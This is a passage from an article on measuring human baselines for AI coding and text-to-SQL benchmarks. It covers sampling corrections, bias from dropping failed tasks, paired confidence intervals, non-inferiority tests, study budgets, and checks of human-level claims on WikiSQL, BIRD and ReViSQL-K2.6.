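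Qiu tested this kind of correction on 129 public sets of SWE-bench Verified results. Choosing projects at random and then tasks within them made scores three to four points too low on average, because it gave small projects too much weight. Reweighting by difficulty removed most of that error. It also reduced random variation enough to make the score more precise than an unweighted score from 40 tasks drawn at random.

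Reweighting works only if the tasks people attempted in each group are typical of that group. If the organisers chose the ten clearest hard tasks, 60% would still be too high.

### Removing tasks that people failed

METR cut its set of shortest tasks from 71 to 66 by removing those that more than one baseliner had failed. This is a sensible way to find bad tasks, but removing tasks because people failed them also automatically raised the human score.

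METR's numbers allow a rough estimate of the increase. People attempted each task three or four times and succeeded in 95% of attempts on the final 66 tasks. If the five removed tasks had as many attempts as the others, they accounted for 15 to 20 attempts and at most ten successes. The success rate on all 71 tasks was therefore between 88% and 91%, so the filter raised it by three to seven percentage points.

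The filter would raise the score even if every task were sound. Suppose four people attempt each of 71 sound tasks, and each person has a 90% chance of passing each task. About 5% of the tasks will have two or more failures by luck. Removing those three or four tasks raises the expected score on the rest to 92%.

Designers can use human failures to decide which tasks to inspect, and remove a task only if a reviewer finds a fault in it. They should also inspect some tasks that people passed, because weak tests and shared mistakes can produce undeserved passes. Publishing the score with and without the removed tasks also helps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines, has researchers report which of their analysis plans they fixed in advance. For a human baseline, the plan should include the rules for dropping tasks and participants, since a designer who already knows the scores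 can easily find a reason to exclude a weak engineer.

### Comparing people and a model on the same tasks

When people and a model attempt the same tasks, the designer should compare them task by task. A task that both solve, or both fail, contributes nothing to the difference between their scores. Let b be the number of tasks that only the people solved and c the number that only the model solved. The people's lead is (b − c)/n, and for results that are either pass or fail, Miller's paired formula comes to almost exactly

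$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

On Exec-CSN, with four revisions each, the students solved 44 of the 64 tasks and GPT-4 solved 37, a lead of 11 points. Xie and colleagues give only the totals, which fit very different patterns:

| Solved only by students | Solved only by GPT-4 | 95% interval for the students' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 to 19 points |
| 13 | 6 | −2 to 24 points |
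| 27 | 20 | −10 to 32 points |

In the first pattern, the students solved everything GPT-4 did and seven more tasks, which would be fairly good evidence that they were better. In the other patterns, their lead could be luck. Publishing each task's result would show which row is closest to the truth. These intervals treat the tasks as independent, so a full analysis would resample by student as well.

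People and the model may still differ in ability when the interval includes negative numbers. In the second row, the difference isn't statistically significant, yet the students could be as much as 24 points ahead. Small studies often have inconclusive results like this. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) concluded that many human evaluations in language research were too small to detect the differences they were testing for, and recommended having more people judge each item.

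Running the model more times makes the comparison more precise, but only up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, a comparison of two models on 198 tasks, with one attempt per task, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points. With ten attempts per task by both models, the same chance would apply to a difference of 7.5 points. If engineers replaced one of the models and attempted each task only once, while the other model still made ten attempts, the same formula gives about 11 points.

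To show that a model is about as good as people, a designer can use a non-inferiority test like the one in the reverse-engineering study. The designer sets a margin, which is the largest shortfall allowed. If the margin is five percentage points, the lower confidence limit for the model's score minus the people's score has to be above −5. The one-sided interval multiplies the standard error by 1.645 instead of 1.96.

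Suppose a model scores one point below the engineers, and the two differ on 15% of tasks. With 100 independent tasks, the lower limit on the difference is −7.4 points and the model fails the non-inferiority test. With 500 tasks and the same scores, the limit is −3.8 points and the model passes. A small study therefore makes non-inferiority harder to show and "no significant difference" easier to report.

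The designer has to choose the margin before seeing the results and give a practical reason for it. A model can be significantly worse than people and still pass. For example, if the margin is five points and the model trails by three, with an interval from −4.5 to −1.5, it is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin.

### A budget for plus or minus five points

Suppose a designer wants a human score for SWE-bench Verified with an interval of plus or minus 5 points, and expects engineers to solve about 85% of the tasks. If attempts were independent, the number needed would be

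$$n_0=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.85\times 0.15}{0.05^2}\approx 196$$

An expected score of 95% would need only 73 attempts, and one of 50% would need 384.

The designer then has to allow for differences between engineers. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of about 8 points, which makes ρ about 0.05. If each engineer attempts m different tasks, drawn at random from the benchmark, the number of engineers needed is

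$$k=\frac{n_0\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{m}$$

To calculate the hours, we assume that a successful attempt takes 48 minutes, in line with the earlier estimate of 400 hours for 500 tasks. We also assume that failed attempts use all of a four-hour limit and that everyone gets an hour of practice.

| Tasks per engineer | Engineers | Total tasks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 240 | 355 |
| 10 | 29 | 290 | 400 |
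| 20 | 20 | 400 | 532 |

The middle plan is a reasonable choice. Each engineer would work for about 14 hours, and the study would cost about $57,000 at METR's rate of $143.61 an hour. The first plan needs fewer hours, but the designer would have to find 19 more skilled engineers. With fewer than ten engineers, adding tasks could not narrow the interval to 5 points either way, because differences between the engineers alone would make it wider than that.

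The weakest assumption is the value of ρ. If engineers' true scores varied by 16 points instead of 8, the middle plan would need 55 people and about 760 hours. A designer can start with a dozen engineers, estimate how much their true scores vary, and then decide how many more to recruit.

Showing that a model matches people takes more data than measuring the human score. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the average engineer, and their results differ on 20% of tasks. With the middle plan's 290 attempts, the model would pass a five-point non-inferiority test only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 640 attempts and 880 hours, with a second engineer attempting some of the tasks.

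## Checking a claim that a model is near human level

A model's benchmark score is much easier to check than a human score, because anyone with access to the model can run it again. To get a result on BIRD's hidden test set, a team sends its system to the organisers, who usually reply within ten days. Nobody can repeat the test that produced the human score of 92.96%, because BIRD's website describes the people who took it only as data engineers and database students.

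Each missing detail prevents a different check. If the designer doesn't report the participants' experience, a score of 60% could be a strong result for novices or a weak one for experts. If the task sample is unpublished, as it is for the 97% human score that writers quote for BigCodeBench, nobody can score the model on the same tasks. If the time limit isn't reported, a checker can't tell whether people ran out of time or lacked the skill to solve a task. Without each person's result on each task, a checker can't calculate an uncertainty interval that accounts for differences between people, or read the tasks that people solved and the model didn't, or the reverse.

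### How often the details are missing

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models against a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline. The checklist is based on recommendations they drew from research on measurement theory and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and models. They also published their review data.

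*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, 47 gave a score, but only one stated a time limit. An AI model found the relevant passages in each report, and one of the researchers checked every entry against the source. Reports on coding benchmarks may include these details more often, but nobody has published a similar count for them.

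*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a developer should report about a baseline. Its authors consulted 23 experts and wrote it for chemical and biological evaluations, but they expect it to extend fairly easily to fields such as cybersecurity. A developer who used a human baseline should report:

- who the participants were and how the developer recruited them;
- their results, and any differences between their test and the model's;
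- how the developer got people to show what they could do.

A developer without a baseline should explain why one was unsuitable or impractical, and offer another comparison. These items concern the quality of the report, so a developer could satisfy all of them by fully describing a poor baseline. A version for coding would also need to cover whether people could look things up, the number of submissions, and what they could learn from the tests.

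*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they fell short. The developers included many of the details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

### Eight questions for the checker

The questions below start with those that can end the check early. Statistical questions come last because a confidence interval can't fix a comparison between different tasks or different kinds of work.

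1. What does "human level" mean in this claim? The figure may be an average, the best individual's score or the share of tasks that a group solved between them.
2. Where did the human figure come from? Follow it back to the study that measured it. If the trail ends at a guess, there is no baseline to check.
3. Did people and the model attempt the same tasks? If people attempted a sample, use the model's score on that sample.
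4. Did they do the same work under the same conditions? Compare the form of the answer, the information and tools available, the time and the number of submissions.
5. Who were the people? Look for their number, experience and pay, and for any practice they had with the benchmark.
6. Did the same answer key score both sides, and is it correct? Read some of the tasks on which the two sides disagreed, and some that both passed.
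7. Could either side have known the answers? A model may have seen them in training, and a participant may have helped to write them.
8. Is the difference larger than its uncertainty? For a claim of equality, check that the data rule out a shortfall large enough to matter.

Benchmarks that turn English questions into SQL database queries provide three good test cases, because researchers have claimed human-level results on them since 2019.

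### WikiSQL in 2019

WikiSQL has about 80,000 questions, each about a single table from Wikipedia. *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization* (Hwang, Yim and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model named SQLova and described its accuracy as "super-human". SQLova scored 91.0%, and people scored 88.3%. Much stronger models have replaced SQLova, but the claim is worth checking because the researchers published enough detail to do so.

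The human figure comes from the paper's own study. The 2.7-point lead compares scores on the same 1,551 questions, drawn at random from a test set of 15,878. That makes it a better comparison than the 1.3-point lead in the paper's summary, which uses the model's score on the full test set.

The claim runs into trouble at the fourth question. One example in the paper asks how many points the South Korean player has in a table of golfers. The model has to produce this query:

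```sql
SELECT Points WHERE Country = South Korea
```

The human participants wrote no SQL. Their instructions were to copy a value such as `5400` from the table, calculate a number such as a count, or report that the table held no answer.

The people and the model also had different information. The people could read the whole table, while the model had only the question and the column headings. However, the model could discard queries that failed to run or returned nothing. Without this step, it scored 86.8% on the same questions, 1.5 points below the people.

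The participants were 246 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They had to live in the United States, have completed at least 1,000 jobs and have a 95% acceptance rate, none of which requires knowledge of databases. When a question joined several conditions with "and", the workers tended to apply only one condition. An engineer who writes such conditions every week would probably make this mistake less often.

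Hwang and colleagues corrected errors in the answer key before scoring the people, but they mention no such correction for the model, SQLova. It is hard to predict how scoring SQLova with a corrected key would change its lead. Among 100 development questions on which SQLova's query differed from the reference, the reference was wrong in 49, and SQLova's query was right in 41 of those. That suggests a corrected key would raise its score. But the researchers sampled only questions on which the queries differed, so the sample can't show how often SQLova was marked correct for repeating an error in the key.

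The lead is unlikely to be luck. It amounts to about 42 questions, and treating the answers as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 4.8 points. The study therefore supports the narrow claim that SQLova found the right values in small tables slightly more often than online workers did.

The researchers made their code and human evaluation data public, so anyone could settle that narrow claim by scoring both sets of answers against the same corrected key, if the release includes the corrections. Comparing SQLova with engineers would require new data, collected by asking people who know SQL to write queries for the same questions.

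### The top of BIRD's leaderboard

BIRD's leaderboard supports the opposite claim, that models still trail people. Thinking Machines put the best score at 82% in August 2026. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a November survey, lists the strongest published test result as 81.67%, by the system Agentar-Scale-SQL.

Both figures are higher than the 80.04% that The Decoder reported for Google's Gemini-SQL2, but that score appears to come from a separate ranking of single trained models. Google Cloud, which announced a leading score of 76.13% in that ranking in November 2025, says the ranking's rules restrict complex preprocessing, retrieval and agent software. The main leaderboard is therefore a better guide to the best that AI can do.

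Agentar-Scale-SQL is 11.3 points below the human score, a gap of about 202 of the test set's 1,789 questions. The comparison passes the third question, because people and models answered the same test set with hints. It is less clear whether they worked under the same conditions. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agentar-Scale-SQL runs candidate queries, revises them after errors and then selects one. BIRD's designers don't state whether people could also run their queries.

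The larger problem is that the people tested were BIRD's own annotators, who had long practice with the benchmark and may share the errors in its answer key.

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, estimated how common errors are in BIRD's public development set. They had four AI models answer every question, then built a detector that uses the disagreements to predict which reference queries are wrong. The detector flagged 37.2% of the questions in the corrected release of November 2025. On 200 questions that the researchers checked by hand, it caught 86% of the real errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound queries. Correcting for both kinds of mistake gives

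$$\frac{0.372-0.09}{0.86-0.09}\approx 0.37$$

so about 37% of the reference queries are faulty, with a 95% interval of 30% to 43%. BIRD's corrections had helped only a little. The researchers had found 68 errors in their 200 questions before the update, and 47 of those were still there afterwards.

The test set's reference queries are hidden, so its error rate is unknown. If 37% of them were faulty too, models might already match people on the sound questions. To produce the 11.3-point gap, the annotators would only have to agree with the faulty references about 31 percentage points more often than Agentar-Scale-SQL does (11.3 / 0.37 ≈ 31). That is possible for people who learned from the experts who settled the answer key. But if fewer than 11.3% of the test questions are faulty, they can't account for the whole gap, so the annotators must also have done better on the sound ones.

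Zhou and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of errors in the test set by comparing how 30 leading systems rank on it and on the development set. About 83% of pairs of systems ranked in the same order on both. They would have expected about 70% if errors had scrambled the development ranking and the test set were clean, so they regard the result as consistent with similar errors in both sets. This evidence is weak because their calculation assumes that every correction changes the gap between two systems by the largest possible amount. That assumption exaggerates how much errors would scramble a ranking, so the 70% figure is too low.

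Other evidence also suggests that models' scores are too low. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) audited BIRD and two similar benchmarks and traced more than two-thirds of a system's apparent failures to flawed labels. Agentar-Scale-SQL failed about 328 test questions. At the same rate, flawed labels would account for about 220 of those failures, slightly more than the 202 questions that separate it from the annotators. This doesn't show that the system matches the annotators, because its answer can be wrong even when the label is too, and the annotators' failures would need the same review.

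BIRD's team could largely settle the matter without releasing its hidden test set. It could publish how many people took the test, how long they had, whether they could run queries, and which questions, by number, each person passed. Outside experts could then privately examine the 328 questions that Agentar-Scale-SQL failed, the 126 that the annotators failed, and a random sample of those that both passed. They would need to publish only the totals.

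### A claim of human-level SQL in 2026

In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines and researchers from the University of Illinois published a post about a model with "human-level accuracy" at writing SQL from questions. They trained the model, ReViSQL-K2.6, from the open model Kimi-K2.6 on 2,500 of BIRD's training questions, after correcting errors in 61% of them. The training rewarded queries that returned the right result and penalized two behaviors, one of which was ignoring the hints.

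Zhu and colleagues describe the evaluation in the accompanying technical report. They used two corrected versions of the same 498 questions from BIRD's development set:

| Questions and hints | Reference queries | One answer | Majority vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, errors left in | corrected | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| Corrected | corrected | 93.8% | 94.2% |

The post's claim that the model exceeds the human mark of 92.96% is based on the model's 93.0% score. On 498 questions, that lead is less than half a question. With one answer instead of a vote, the model falls about eight questions short of the human mark. The vote is fair because the model chooses among its own drafts without seeing how the benchmark would score them, but the claim should state that the score depends on a vote.

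The comparison fails at the third question because the annotators were scored on BIRD's hidden test set, and nobody has published a human score for these 498 questions. Zhu and colleagues fairly describe the 92.96% as a "proxy".

Nobody knows whether the annotators would score above or below 92.96% on these versions. In the first version, the researchers corrected the reference query but not the hint, so a person who follows a mistaken hint gets the question wrong. On BIRD's test set, the uncorrected reference query might contain the same mistake, and that person's answer would then count as correct. The second version doesn't have this problem, so people might score higher on it than they did on the original test.

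Many of the model's failures would be hard for a skilled engineer to avoid. Zhu and colleagues read all the remaining failures across both versions and judged that in 69% of them, the question was ambiguous and the model had chosen a reasonable reading that differed from the reference.

The model also had some of the annotators' advantages. It trained on corrected BIRD questions, much as the annotators learned from the experts' corrections. The group behind the model worked on the corrected evaluation questions too, so the training data and the answer key may follow the same conventions, such as how to handle ties and duplicate rows. This makes the comparison with BIRD's practised annotators fairer, but we learn little from it about how the model compares with an engineer new to the benchmark.

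ReViSQL-K2.6 may also have memorised answers, since BIRD's development questions have been public since 2023. Nobody has tested it for this, but *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports a check on Opus, an Anthropic model. Opus's answers matched the text of the reference query in 20.9% of cases, though two people can write the same simple query independently. On 83 questions whose correct result changed in BIRD's 2025 revision, a system built on Opus gave the old result 39 times and the new one 26 times. A smaller model gave the old result 15 times and the new one 24 times. These differences could all be due to chance.

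The statistics are the strongest part of the claim. The 95% interval for the 93.0% score runs from 90.4% to 94.9%, and Zhu and colleagues point out that 92.96% lies inside it. That alone would be weak evidence of equality, but the interval is fairly narrow. If the two sets of questions were equally hard and had equally good answer keys, the scores would rule out a shortfall of more than about two points, even after allowing for chance in the human score. But the two sets may not be comparable.

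Outsiders can already check the model's score, because Thinking Machines has linked to the code, data and training recipes. Checking the human score needs new work, such as having engineers who know SQL answer the same 498 questions with the same hints, access to the databases and one submission each. An easier step would be to submit ReViSQL-K2.6 to BIRD's hidden test set, which was not among the four benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues used. The model and the annotators would then have answered the same questions, although any errors in the hidden answer key would still favour the annotators.

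### The case against requiring a baseline

A rough human figure is often good enough. In July 2023 GPT-4 led BIRD's leaderboard, 38 points behind people. A year later the best system listed on BIRD's website scored 71.83%, 21 points behind. Removing the hints had lowered the human score by 20.6 points, so until about mid-2024 people would have been ahead even if the human figure was too high by that much. With the best score at about 82%, an 11-point error would be enough to put the model ahead. A one-point error could decide whether ReViSQL-K2.6 is ahead of people or behind them.

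The direction of an error in the human score also matters. Suppose tired or rushed engineers score 70% when they could have scored 85%. A model that scores 50% is behind by either figure, but one that scores 75% appears to be ahead only because the human score is too low. Checking that the human score isn't too low is therefore more important when the claim is that a model has passed people than when the claim is that it is behind.

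Cost is a more serious objection. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that few experts can write tasks hard enough for the best models, and that the cost of such tasks rises faster and faster as models improve. Its evidence on pay comes from micro1, a platform for expert workers. The paper covers the cost of writing tasks, but a designer would need equally capable people to attempt them.

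The expense of human baselines is a good reason not to measure a human score for every benchmark, especially when each task takes a person a week. But a developer who has paid for a baseline should still report the number of people and the time limit, which takes one sentence. The expense also grows as models approach the human score, because the number of attempts needed to detect a gap rises with the inverse square of its size. If results are equally variable, detecting a five-point difference takes about 36 times as many attempts as detecting a 30-point difference. A laboratory that can't afford such a study can still publish its model's score without calling it human-level.

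Publishing people's attempts can also spoil a benchmark, since a successful attempt contains the answer. Esposito and Zhang represent the usefulness of a task for telling models apart as

$$d=\phi(\theta-c)\,(1-z)$$

where θ is the task's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and φ is a function that is highest when the two are equal. The exposure z runs from 0 for a task that models and developers have no way to anticipate to 1 for one that has become fully predictable. At z = 1 the task is useless, however well its difficulty suits the models. This is an assumption of their model rather than a measurement, but it fits the experience with SWE-bench Verified, where models could recall the original fixes.

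Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the tasks private and publishing the procedures. Readers could still see how the designer chose the participants, what they could look up and how long they had. The designer can also publish results by task number without revealing the tasks. When a benchmark comes from public code, as SWE-bench does, the original solutions are already online, so publishing people's attempts adds less risk.

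Secrecy is harder to defend when the scores are close, because the conclusion may depend on a few disputed tasks that someone outside the lab needs to read. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a workable arrangement for sensitive details, in which the developer shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the published report.

Finally, a benchmark can rank models without any human score, and Esposito and Zhang's formula doesn't contain one. A company choosing between two models may only need to know which is better, and a ranking is enough for that if the gap is large and the answer key is sound. But a ranking can't show how a model compares with people, because the best model could be far below a skilled engineer or far above one.

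Small differences between top scores can be unreliable even for ranking models. Under cautious assumptions, Zhou and colleagues calculated that errors in BIRD's development set could account for any gap of less than 5.09 points, which left the first-placed system indistinguishable from the next 20. As models improve, ambiguous and faulty tasks tend to make up more of their remaining failures, so skilled people's attempts at those tasks are useful even for comparing models with each other. If careful engineers give the same "wrong" answer as the second-placed model, the leader may just be better at guessing the answer key.
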